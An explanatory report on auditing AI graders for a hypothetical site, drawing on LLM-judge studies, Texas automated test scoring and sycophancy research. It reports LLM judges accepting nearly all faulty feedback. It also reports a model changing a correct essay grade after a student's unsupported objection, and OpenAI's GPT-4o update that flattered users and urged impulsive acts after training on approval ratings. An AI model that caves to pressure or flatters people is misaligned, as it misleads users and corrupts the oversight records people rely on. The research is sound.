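In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the National University of Singapore, had AI models check one another and people check the results. They took 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and had 14 models write feedback on each one. Each model then labelled every piece of feedback, including its own, as valid or invalid. Feedback was invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't there. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, and the labelling for five of those took about 200 person-hours.

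Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (their specificity) but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (their sensitivity). Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also wrongly rejected about 16% of the valid feedback.

Overall accuracy hides this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. At that rate, 75 of every 1,000 pieces of feedback would be invalid. A grader that accepts 96% of the valid ones and rejects 25% of the invalid ones would be right about 907 times, while a grader that accepts everything would be right 925 times. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a summary of the project, describes a grader like the first as "essentially rubber-stamping everything".

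The researchers wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and they compared several ways of combining the 14 graders:

| Method | Use of human labels | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single grader | None | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | None | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing labels | None | 4.8 |
| Reject if any 4 of 14 graders object, after repair | To choose the number 4 | 2.8 |
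| Regression without human labels | None | 15.8 |
| Regression with five labelled sets | To estimate each grader's errors | 1.2 |

Part of the trouble with majority voting was that feedback needed eight "valid" votes to pass, and about 9.7% of the graders' labels were missing or unusable, often because a model hadn't returned its answer in the right format. Repairing many of those labels removed most of the error.

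But the repair couldn't make the graders notice more faults. A majority vote catches invalid feedback only if about half the panel objects, and most of these graders rarely objected to anything, so the vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four graders veto a piece of feedback raised this to 30.9%, while rejecting little more of the valid feedback.

No voting rule can catch a fault that every grader misses. If each of the 14 graders independently caught 25% of the invalid feedback, all of them would miss only 0.75^14 ≈ 2% of it. Even if each caught only 15%, all of them would miss about 10%. In fact, all 14 missed 26% according to the paper's text, or 29% according to a figure caption, so at least a quarter of the invalid feedback would have passed even if a single objection had been enough to reject it.

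The regression assumes that the graders are biased and uses the human labels to estimate how often each one accepts valid feedback and how often it rejects invalid feedback. From these rates and the graders' votes, it then estimates what share of a new model's feedback is valid. With labels for one model's feedback, it matched the best voting rule. With labels for five, its error on the sixth was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the best panel.

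That comparison may make the regression look better than it is. The 1.2 appears to be an average over six tests, each on one model, while the 2.8 is the panel's worst result on any of the six. The regression also assumes that a grader's error rates stay the same whichever model wrote the feedback. And it corrects a total, so a student can't use it to find out which piece of feedback was wrong. On Plainspoken, it might give a good estimate of the share of misleading posts without identifying the bus-lane post as one of them.

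### Where AI checks work well

AI graders are sometimes as good as people. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark short answers to maths, factual and reading questions. Two people marked 400 of the same answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.95 between the two people, and 0.97 and 0.93 between the grader and each of them. The sample contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so the grader couldn't have done well by approving everything. The grader was also just as accurate on answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash as on answers from GPT-4o, so there was no sign that it favoured its own model's answers.

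This is a good reason not to demand human review of every AI verdict. But the grader had a reference answer for each question, which probably explains much of the contrast with Singapore. Nobody can give a grader a reference answer for whether the bus-lane post was meant to mislead. Chauhan and colleagues also needed people to mark the 400 answers before they could know that their grader was reliable.

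Ordinary software can confirm, without any AI judgement, that a cited report exists, that its publication date is right, and that a quoted sentence appears in it word for word. Such a check gives the same result every time, and there is no reason to expect it to fail on the same posts as a language model. If the bus-lane post quotes a sentence that isn't in the council's report, a text search will find the problem more reliably than a panel of graders.

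Plainspoken should run these checks first, but a post can pass all of them and still mislead. Suppose the author accurately quotes the report as saying that buses ran 20% faster, but the report's next sentence limits this to one route. The text search would find the quotation and pass the post. It would also miss an omission, such as the author's failure to mention the school holidays.

Disagreement between AI graders can also be useful. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest, so a site with little reviewing time could reasonably send split verdicts to people first. If it sent only those, nobody would look at the unanimous mistakes, which is one reason to keep the audit sample.

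### What human labels add

Human labels let a site see errors that its graders share. The error correlations above could not have been calculated from the graders' votes alone, because votes show only how often graders agree. Kohli needed the 100 people's verdicts to find that unanimous panels were wrong 9.1% of the time. The regression in Singapore was worse than a majority vote until it had some human labels. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure graders' accuracy and find their shared mistakes before relying on their votes.

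People can also bring in facts that no grader had. The resident who remembers the school holidays can supply a missing fact that anyone can then check, which is more than a third vote on the same text. A grader with a search tool might find the holiday dates too, but it would first have to identify them as possibly relevant.

People also share errors. Kohli estimated that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models provided. But the same people's majority verdict defined the right answers, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues described earlier, people often agreed with one another about a chain of thought and were wrong. Human labels help find the graders' shared errors to the extent that people's mistakes have different causes from the graders' mistakes, and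 the labels still need checking against evidence where there is any.

The labels also have to come from people's own judgement, so reviewers shouldn't see the grader's score first. If a user asks a chatbot whether the bus-lane post is misleading and pastes its answer into the dispute form, Plainspoken records another AI label as a human one. The form could at least ask for the fact or passage behind the objection, which reviewers can check even if a chatbot found it.

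## What does a complaint about a score show?

A reader who disputes the bus-lane post's score of 81 shows that she disagrees with it and cares enough to say so. She may have found a mistake, but people dispute scores for at least five reasons, and Plainspoken should respond to each differently.

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Grader error | The rubric penalises omitted facts, and the grader missed the school holidays | Correct the score |
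| Unclear rubric | The rubric doesn't say whether the author must have known the omitted fact | Rewrite the rubric |
| User error | The reader has the wrong dates for the holidays | Keep the score and explain it |
| Different standards | The reader thinks every post should give both sides, which the rubric doesn't ask for | Decide whose standard applies |
| Self-interest | The author wants a higher score for their own post | Judge the objection on its evidence |

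One complaint can have several causes. An author may want a higher score for selfish reasons and still be right that the grader misread the post, so a selfish motive is no reason to reject the complaint. The motive matters more when the site counts complaints, because the same author would not complain about a score that was too high.

People who complain about a score often can't tell which cause is responsible. In 2024, school superintendents in Texas noticed that far more pupils were getting zero for written answers on state tests, and they suspected the software that had recently started to grade them. The Dallas superintendent put the share of zeros at 45% to 50%, depending on the year group. According to NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system*, the state's education agency blamed the rubric. Under the old rubric, almost any attempt earned some credit, while under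 the new one an off-topic answer got zero even if its grammar was perfect. The superintendents had noticed a real change, but a stricter rubric and faulty software would look much the same to a school district. To tell them apart, people would have to score the same answers under the new rubric and compare their scores with the software's.

### Which errors draw complaints

Suppose Plainspoken's grader gives 10,000 scores, of which 500 are too low and 500 are too high. Only authors complain, and they contest 30% of the scores that are too low and none that are too high. They also contest 2% of the correct scores, because some authors misread the rubric or hope to get a higher score anyway.

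| Score | Number | Share contested | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Too high | 500 | 0% | 0 |
| Correct | 9,000 | 2% | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 330 |

Reviewers who handle all 330 complaints perfectly will uphold 150 of them, or 45%, and raise those scores. Another 850 scores are wrong but drew no complaint, 350 of them too low and 500 too high. The grader has no overall bias, since 500 scores are too low and 500 too high, but anyone who looks only at the complaints will conclude that it is too harsh.

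Correcting scores only when a complaint is justified creates a bias. Afterwards, 350 scores are too low and 500 are too high, so the published scores are slightly too high on average. Adding a few points to every score in response to the complaints would increase this bias.

The number of complaints is also a poor guide to the number of errors. Suppose an update makes the grader more lenient, so that 2,000 scores are now too high, 500 are too low and 7,500 are correct. If authors behave as before, they will lodge 150 + 150 = 300 complaints. Errors rise from 1,000 to 2,500, while complaints fall by 30.

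Letting readers complain too would bring in some of the missing objections, since readers have less reason to protect an author's score. The sample would still be unbalanced, because readers contest the scores of posts they read and care about, perhaps more often when they dislike the conclusion, and no one complains about an omission that no one notices.

### Rescoring requests in Texas

Texas shows how this works with real complaints. Its state tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), include essays and shorter written answers. Since December 2023, an automated engine has scored about three-quarters of these answers, and people have scored the rest. The scores concern writing, not honesty, and the engine isn't a language model. Its developers program it to imitate the scores people gave to thousands of earlier answers. The case is therefore relevant to how people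 choose which scores to contest, but it isn't evidence about whether a grader can detect dishonesty.

A school district that doubts a score can ask the state to have a person rescore the answer. *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), a Texas Tribune story carried by the San Antonio television station KSAT, gives the number of requests for reading tests each spring. The 2025 count of raised scores comes from *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), which The Dallas Morning News published while the state was still reviewing requests.

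| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | – | – |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 by late July | about 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | over 13,300 | about 21% |

The last percentage assumes that all of the 2026 increases came from requests. The state also began rescoring some essays automatically that school year, and this changed which tests the districts had left to contest.

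Under the rules in the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, a district pays $50 for each request that doesn't improve the score. It pays nothing if the score goes up, and the state doesn't lower scores on review, so the district risks only the fee. If a higher score is worth *V* dollars to the district and the chance of getting one is *p*, a request is worthwhile when:

p × V > (1 − p) × $50

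At *p* = 21%, the higher score has to be worth about $190, which is not much to a district. A few extra points can move a pupil from failing to passing, and the results count toward each school's A-to-F rating. After several years of poor results, the state can replace a district's elected school board. Dallas officials estimated that requested and automatic rescores together improved the ratings of five of their schools in 2026.

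Districts consider all this when choosing which tests to submit. *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (KSAT, 2026) reports that Northside says it used "internal modeling" to identify schools for requests. It chose 60 tests from one school, and three reached a higher performance level. North East looked at its pupils' scores, decided that rescoring wouldn't help them or its schools' ratings, and requested none. One district submitted tests from pupils who were two points below the next level, because the state was already rescoring those one point below.

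None of this is improper, but it means the requests show where a higher score would be useful as well as where a score looked wrong.

The fee also affects who complains. The principal of a Dallas high school where most pupils come from low-income families told The Dallas Morning News that parents there were unlikely to risk $50 on a second opinion. The Arlington school district, by contrast, paid more than $170,000 to have people regrade 4,300 tests, according to CBS News Texas' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. If the district paid the usual $50 per test, at least 3,400 of those tests came back no higher. A site that charged for disputes would probably get fewer frivolous ones, but it would also lose justified ones from people who couldn't afford to risk the fee.

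Requests rose more than twentyfold in two years, although the engine's share of the scoring stayed roughly the same. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the rise to press coverage and to superintendents talking to one another. Rachel White, an education researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, took it as a sign that educators increasingly disagree with the scores. Some officials said the free automatic rescores had left them more money for requests. Publicity and spare money could both increase complaints even if the engine's accuracy didn't change.

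### Is the share of successful complaints an error rate?

The share of scores that changed after a challenge is not the Texas engine's error rate. Critics can point out that about a fifth of the contested scores went up, but districts picked those tests partly because a higher score seemed likely, and their requests amounted to only about 2% of the 3.2 million pupils tested. The agency can answer that scores changed on less than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers, but that would be the error rate only if every unchallenged score were correct.

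Rescoring that can only raise scores also makes the original scoring look worse than it is. Suppose two equally competent people would give an essay the same score 70% of the time, with the second person scoring it higher 15% of the time and lower 15% of the time. If the state rescored many such essays and kept only the increases, 15% of the scores would rise even though nobody had scored badly. An agency official made a similar point to one superintendent, attributing the changes to "the inherent variability in evaluating writing".

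In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), districts trying to stop the state from publishing its school ratings cited their success with rescoring as evidence against the scoring engine. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals replied, correctly, that a rescore shows whether the engine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. It also noted that three million tests, with 30 to 60 questions each, will produce some startling results by chance. The districts lost largely because they had called no expert witnesses, so the ruling doesn't establish that the engine was accurate.

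It is also hard to say whether people or the engine made more of the mistakes. Of the scores that went up in 2026, the engine had given 58% and people had given 42%, though people score only about a quarter of the answers. To compare how often their scores rose, one would need to know how many of the *contested* scores came from people. If it was 42%, human and engine scores rose equally often. If it was 28%, their share of all the answers in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, then about 31% of the contested human scores rose, compared with 17% of the engine's. Even that wouldn't show that people are worse scorers, because Texas sends them the answers on which the engine is least confident.

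Complaints can still point to a real problem. In 2025, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted came back with higher scores, compared with 28% of all submitted tests. In Dallas, 85% of roughly 450 third-grade tests came back with higher scores, and nearly 40% of the scores rose by at least four points out of ten.

The size of those increases is less alarming than it looks, because the 2024 rules can turn a small disagreement about ideas into a large change in the score. An essay that gets zero for its ideas also gets zero for grammar and spelling, and the final score adds two readers' marks or doubles one expert's. If an expert moves an essay from 0 to 1 for ideas and then gives it 1 for grammar and spelling, the total goes from 0 to 4. It is harder to explain why third-grade scores rose so often. Districts may have been unusually good at picking third-grade tests to challenge,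 but a fault specific to that grade seems at least as likely, and someone should look for one.

### Taking an audit sample

To find out how often a grader is wrong, a site has to check scores that nobody chose for being suspicious. If Plainspoken draws 400 of its 10,000 scores at random and people label them, it should find about 40 errors, roughly half of them in each direction. The estimated error rate would have a standard error of:

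√(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015

That is 1.5 percentage points, so the site's operators could be reasonably confident that between 7% and 13% of its scores are wrong. They could also see that the grader isn't too harsh overall.

Checking complaints is a more efficient way to find individual errors than checking random scores. In the example, reviewers find 150 errors in 330 complaints, while 330 random scores would contain about 33. The site therefore has good reason to collect both complaints and random samples, as long as it never treats the share of complaints that are correct as the grader's error rate.

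Texas does take a random sample. In spring 2024, the engine scored all 9.7 million written reading and language answers, and about 10% went at random to human scorers who couldn't see the engine's score. If the engine and a person disagreed, the person's score stood. Cambium Assessment, the company behind the engine, then compared the two sets of scores in several ways. One was the difference between their averages:

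standardised difference = (engine's average − humans' average) / standard deviation of the scores

Cambium's limit was 0.15 in either direction, and it reported that the engine met all of its criteria on every question. A measure like this would be near zero for Plainspoken's unbiased grader, however many authors complained about low scores.

This result is not conclusive, because Cambium was testing its own product and had used some of the random sample to reprogram the engine before testing it on the full sample. The sample also left out some of the harshest scores. The engine automatically gives zero to some essays, including those that have fewer than nine words or are mostly copied from the test, and never sends them to human scorers. In third grade, such rules applied to about 16% of essays, more than in any other grade.

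The published figures don't show that these zeros caused the third-grade complaints a year later. But if one of the rules were faulty, the random sample could not reveal it, while a teacher who read the essay might. Plainspoken should draw its audit sample from every score it publishes, including any that a simple rule decides before the grader runs.

A routine review can also catch mistakes in the scoring rules. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that the state's annual review of more than 1.6 million exams had given extra credit to about 27,200 students, roughly twice the number of scores raised on request. The review covered answers in which students type a word, number or phrase. The agency's example was a student who types "ferst" when the correct answer is "first". The automated engine had scored none of the answers whose scores changed, so improving it would not have fixed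 these mistakes.

### Rating before seeing the score

Anyone who disputes a score has already seen it, and their own judgement may have shifted towards it, an effect called *anchoring*. Suppose a reader would have given the bus-lane post 40 without seeing the grader's score of 81. After seeing it, she moves about halfway towards it and gives the post 60. The site records a disagreement of 21 points instead of 41. Readers who shift further may not disagree enough to complain.

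Plainspoken could avoid this by hiding the score from, say, one reader in twenty until they have rated the post or declined to. Unlike a dispute form, this would also collect ratings from people who agree with the grader. The sample wouldn't be random, because readers choose what to read and some will skip the question, so the site would still need its audit.

The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges independent evaluations of research papers, has built something close to this. Its research dashboard uses AI to score papers on how useful an evaluation of them would be. On a separate calibration page, people rate real examples before revealing the existing score, and can then flag scores that seem wrong. One of the people running the project describes the page as "very preliminary", but the order of the steps is right because each person commits to a judgment before the score can influence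 it.

A site that copied The Unjournal would have to be careful about which score it reveals. When a paper has human ratings, the dashboard's default score is a mixture of those ratings and the AI's. The Unjournal discloses this and calls its weighting ad hoc. The mixture may well be more useful to someone choosing papers, but anyone testing the AI should compare people's ratings with the AI's own score, because the mixture already includes human ratings.

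### Reasons and reviewers

A dispute form should ask for more than a number. If a reader changes 81 to 40 without comment, the reviewers can't tell whether the grader made a mistake or she just disliked the post. Plainspoken's form could ask four questions:

- Which passage is the problem, or which fact is missing?
- Which line of the rubric does the score break?
- Where can a reviewer check this?
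- Did you write the post, or do you have a stake in the issue?

The answers would help sort complaints by cause. For example, if many people cite the same line of the rubric but read it differently, the cause is probably its wording.

The reviewers then have to reach a verdict, which is harder than it sounds, because they can be anchored too. Even if the site hides the grader's score, a reviewer who knows that an author has appealed can guess that the author wants a higher one. But the reviewers also need to hear the objection, because it may contain a fact, such as the school holidays, that they would never have thought to look up. Plainspoken could do it in stages:

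1. Mix the contested posts with posts from the audit sample.
2. Have two reviewers rate each post separately, without seeing the grader's score or knowing whether anyone has complained.
3. Show them the objection and its evidence, if there is one, and let them rate the post again.
4. If they still disagree, send the post to a more experienced reviewer.
5. Record both ratings, the cause of the dispute and the final verdict, which can be "we can't tell".

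If the reviewers' ratings change between steps 2 and 3, the reviewers learned something from the objection that wasn't in the post. If the ratings don't change and still differ from the grader's, the grader probably misread the post. Texas already does something like steps 2 and 4 for the essays it sends to human scorers. Two people read each essay, and if their marks for ideas or for grammar and spelling are more than one point apart, an expert decides.

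Reviewers should also be able to conclude that a score was too high. Texas understandably rules this out, because families might not appeal if they could lose marks. But a site can protect people who appeal and still keep accurate records. If the bus-lane post's author appeals its score of 81 and the reviewers think it deserves 40, Plainspoken could leave the public score at 81 and still use 40 as a label when it corrects the grader.

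### Choosing which posts experts should label

Expert reviewers can label only a small share of the posts. After they review the complaints and the audit sample, a site might have them spend their remaining time on posts where the grader is likely to be wrong. The obvious way to find those posts is to have the grader output a confidence rating with each score.

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* with seven language models that marked students' answers to science questions. Each model decided whether an answer met one item of a rubric. The researchers measured the model's confidence in three ways: by asking it for a number from 1 to 10, by asking for the verdict five times and counting how many verdicts were in the majority, and by taking the probability the model assigned to its "yes" or "no".

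Asking directly for a confidence value gave the best calibration, in the forecasting sense of how closely confidence matches accuracy. The average gap was about 17 percentage points, which is still large, compared with about 23 for each of the other two methods. Confidence was also usually high, with 86% of the values from asking and from the probabilities above 0.8.

For choosing posts, it matters more whether the grader is *less* confident when it is wrong. It was, but only slightly. Given a random correct grade and a random wrong one, the larger models had stated more confidence in the correct one 61% to 64% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. If a school wanted at least 90% of its unreviewed grades to be right, it could use those models' confidence to skip human review for only 4% of answers on one dataset, 17% on another and 31% on the third.

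*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) reports an even worse result for a model's stated confidence. The model had to predict the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. When a description contained no information, the model's average confidence was 91 out of 100. When a description stated only that the dice were weighted, the model's confidence fell to almost zero, although its predictions were about equally bad in both cases.

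Lail's main argument is that uncertainty has two sources, and more labels can reduce only one of them:

total uncertainty = disagreement among experts + ignorance of where the experts stand

Suppose half of Plainspoken's experts think that leaving out the school holidays was misleading and half don't. Uncertainty about what the next expert will say is then justified, and a hundred more labels won't reduce it. But if no expert has looked at the post, the split isn't yet known, and a few labels would reveal a lot about it.

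Lail's method treats the grader's prediction as though it were worth a certain number of expert labels, which the method calls trust and estimates from labels already collected. The updated estimate is:

share of experts who would say "dishonest" = (trust × grader's prediction + "dishonest" labels) / (trust + all labels)

Suppose the grader predicts a 50–50 split on two posts, and each prediction is given the weight of five labels. The bus-lane post has no labels yet, and a post about parking has ten, split five and five. The estimate is 50% for both, so a rule based only on total uncertainty can't choose between them. But one more "dishonest" label would move the estimate to 3.5/6 ≈ 58% for the bus-lane post and only 8.5/16 ≈ 53% for the parking post, so the expert's time is better spent on the bus-lane post.

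To test this on real disagreement, Lail used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people, and compared how much error each rule would remove by choosing a tenth of the pairs to get another label. Choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, which was practically as good as choosing by ignorance. The model seems to have been about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs, so the choice by ignorance depended mostly on the number of labels. Until somebody shows that the more complicated method works better on real data, Plainspoken could start with the posts that have the fewest labels.

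Whichever rule it uses, the site should record why each post went to the experts. Posts chosen because the grader might be wrong will have more scoring errors than usual, as contested posts do. The site must therefore weight them to account for how it chose them before combining them with the audit sample to estimate an error rate.

### Why the grader shouldn't hear appeals against itself

Reviewers are expensive, so a site will be tempted to let the grader reconsider its own scores, but the grader may change a correct score without good reason. *My Grade is Wrong!* gives an example. A language model correctly placed an essay about controlling internet use at Level 1, because the essay gave one argument on each side. The student replied that the rubric must be wrong, that the arguments for control were both very strong, and that the grade therefore had to be Level 2. The model agreed and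 changed the grade, even though the student had offered no new evidence.

That was in 2024, and newer models may give in less often. But if Plainspoken's grader gave in to all 330 complaints in the earlier example, it would correct 150 scores and spoil 180, raising the number of wrong scores from 1,000 to 1,030. The site's records would show that every appeal succeeded, which would look like proof that the grader had been far too harsh.

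A grader that rarely changes its scores in response to complaints wouldn't solve the problem. If it missed the school holidays because it treats timing as irrelevant to a claim about bus speeds, it may well dismiss a reader's objection about them for the same reason.

*My Grade is Wrong!* proposes a more elaborate grader, meant to respond to good arguments and resist bad ones. Two AI assistants, one inclined to be positive and the other negative, debate the essay. An AI teacher then works out which arguments attack which, and a formal procedure looks for the largest set of arguments that don't conflict with each other and together counter any attacks on them. That set determines the grade. If the student objects, the assistants debate the objection, and any new arguments go through the same procedure.

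On 500 essays that human coders had graded, this system was about as accurate as GPT-4 at first, and significantly more accurate than ordinary models after a challenge. That suggests a grader's design can make it less likely to change a score without good reason. But the assistants and the teacher were all the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so all three could miss something that the model tends to overlook. Some of the computer-science appeals described earlier may also have succeeded simply because the models gave in.

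A human reviewer should therefore make the final decision on a contested score. A language model can save the reviewer time, for instance by finding the disputed passage and the relevant line of the rubric, as long as the reviewer records a first rating before reading what the model found.

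## Do people object to dishonest reasoning or to conclusions they dislike?

A resident who hates the bus lane has a reason to contest a post that defends it, even if the post is honest. She may not realise that this is why she is complaining. *Myside bias* is the tendency to look harder for faults in arguments against one's own view than in arguments for it. A reader with this bias could sincerely report a missing fact in one post on Plainspoken and overlook the same omission in a post she agrees with.

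To measure this, researchers have to separate how good an argument is from whether the reader likes its conclusion. An experiment on claims about COVID-19 gives a rough idea of how much each matters.

### When an argument contradicts the reader

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the US as judges. Half accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it. In each session, a judge said whether a claim was true, discussed it with AI for three rounds, and then gave a final verdict. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. In 448 sessions, the judge had a single AI adviser, which argued for a randomly assigned side and so was right about half the time.

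The published results show how often judges ended up rejecting the adviser's position:

| | Adviser agreed with the judge's first verdict | Adviser contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser was right | 10% | 25% |
| Adviser was wrong | 19% | 49% |

Judges were about 2.5 times as likely to reject a position that contradicted their prior view as one that didn't, and nearly twice as likely to reject a wrong position as a correct one. A rejection was therefore some evidence that the position was wrong, but at least as strong evidence that the judge had already disagreed with it.

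Not all of that is bias. Someone with a good reason for her first verdict should be hard to move, and the judges whom a wrong adviser contradicted had all started out right, so they may have known more. The judges also gave a verdict on the claim, not on the adviser's argument. On the other hand, the claims may have been less divisive than they sound. The sceptics' first verdicts were nearly as accurate as the other group's (59–62% against 63–64%), which suggests that many of the claims didn't touch anyone's convictions. A dispute that does, such as one over a bus lane, could produce more bias than these claims did.

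Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist. But when an adviser contradicted them, judges came to agree with the adviser in 60% of sessions, including about half of the sessions in which the adviser was wrong. Readers who are too easily persuaded could be as big a problem for Plainspoken as readers who refuse to listen.

### Accusations of lying

Some users complain that the author is lying, and people are bad at judging that. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies of 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without special aids or training. The speakers were strangers, and a typical message lasted 52 seconds. People were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

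Judgments made at these rates would be nearly useless on a site where most authors are honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts contain a lie and readers judge every post at the rates Bond and DePaulo found. They would flag 47 of the posts that contain a lie and 351 of the honest ones, so only 12% of the flagged posts would contain a lie, compared with 10% of posts picked at random.

Written posts differ from short spoken messages, but the differences probably don't make lies much easier to detect. In Bond and DePaulo's review, people who read transcripts were about as accurate as people who heard the speaker. Planned lies were harder to detect in experiments that varied preparation, and people generally plan what they post. Knowing the author might help a little, since people who had already seen or heard the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't.

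A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people to judge whether short accounts of bad experiences were true or invented. People who read the accounts as text recognised 59% of the true ones and 39% of the invented ones, about chance on average.

About 60% of the participants also thought that liars correct themselves more often than truth-tellers do when speaking, whereas earlier research suggests that they do so less often. If readers apply this belief to posts, they could distrust an author who honestly and openly corrects a figure.

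Readers may also mistake clumsy writing for dishonesty. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which combined results from 153 samples, found a correlation of 0.59 between how incompetent people seemed and how deceptive others judged them to be. A badly written but sincere post might therefore draw more accusations than a polished, misleading one.

Plainspoken probably can't solve this by finding users who are unusually good at spotting lies. In later work that Science News' *Lie defectives* describes, Bond and DePaulo found that individuals' scores clustered near 54%. The best score, about 75%, was no higher than luck would produce among that many people, and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

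The people in these experiments had only the message to judge by, so the results aren't a reason to dismiss a complaint that a reader can check, such as a claim that a report was misquoted.

### Answers that people like

When readers can't tell whether reasoning is honest, they may judge it by whether it agrees with them. Developers noticed this problem early because they train chatbots partly on people's ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people's ratings can favour answers that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. Researchers call the resulting behaviour *sycophancy*, in which the model flatters people, agrees with them and avoids telling them they are wrong. Rahman and colleagues note that training on human feedback can also unintentionally favour answers that look good but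 mislead.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how people rate sycophantic answers. In their first experiment with people, 804 participants imagined that they had written a real Reddit post about a personal conflict. The forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Each participant then read an AI response that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. Participants rated the quality of the response that took their side 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, and the sycophantic version scored 0.46 points higher.

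Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more, and in written comments they used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for it as for the other version. This is a serious problem for anyone collecting honesty labels, because people who have just been flattered may sincerely report that they got an honest answer.

The comparison in the second experiment was harsh, though. Cheng and colleagues told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the conflicts were ambiguous, so participants may have rated that chatbot lower because it really was unfair to them.

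Naveed and Fain used a more moderate alternative. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be sycophantic to different degrees. The researchers separately tested how well each version stuck to correct answers when a user kept pushing a wrong one.

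| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | 3.66 | 3.73 |
| No special instructions | 60% | – | 4.26 |
| Most sycophantic | 9% | 4.47 | – |

People trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one and found it the least respectful of all. They rated the ordinary and sycophantic versions about the same, although one was right 60% of the time under pressure and another 9%. Because the participants were discussing matters of opinion, they never saw the errors and didn't knowingly choose a less accurate assistant. They may also have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its disagreement, and Naveed and Fain say their experiment can't separate the two.

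In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants thought better of neutral or supportive responses than of critical or extremely flattering ones. Mild bias in the reader's favor may be harder to catch than blatant bias.

People's judgments of a chatbot also depend on what they are asked. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice the most objective.

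So some people can tell an answer they enjoy from an objective one, at least after trying several. Each participant in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues used only one version of the AI, which may be why sycophancy didn't affect how often they called it objective. A reader on Plainspoken also normally sees one post at a time and has nothing to compare it with.

### What happened with GPT-4o

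In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, later the same week, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In this part of training, a model writes responses, *reward signals* rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to the second account, the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The first account's simpler explanation was that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

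The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and added fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also said the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone and style, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and completed the release on 25 April. By that Sunday, it saw that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

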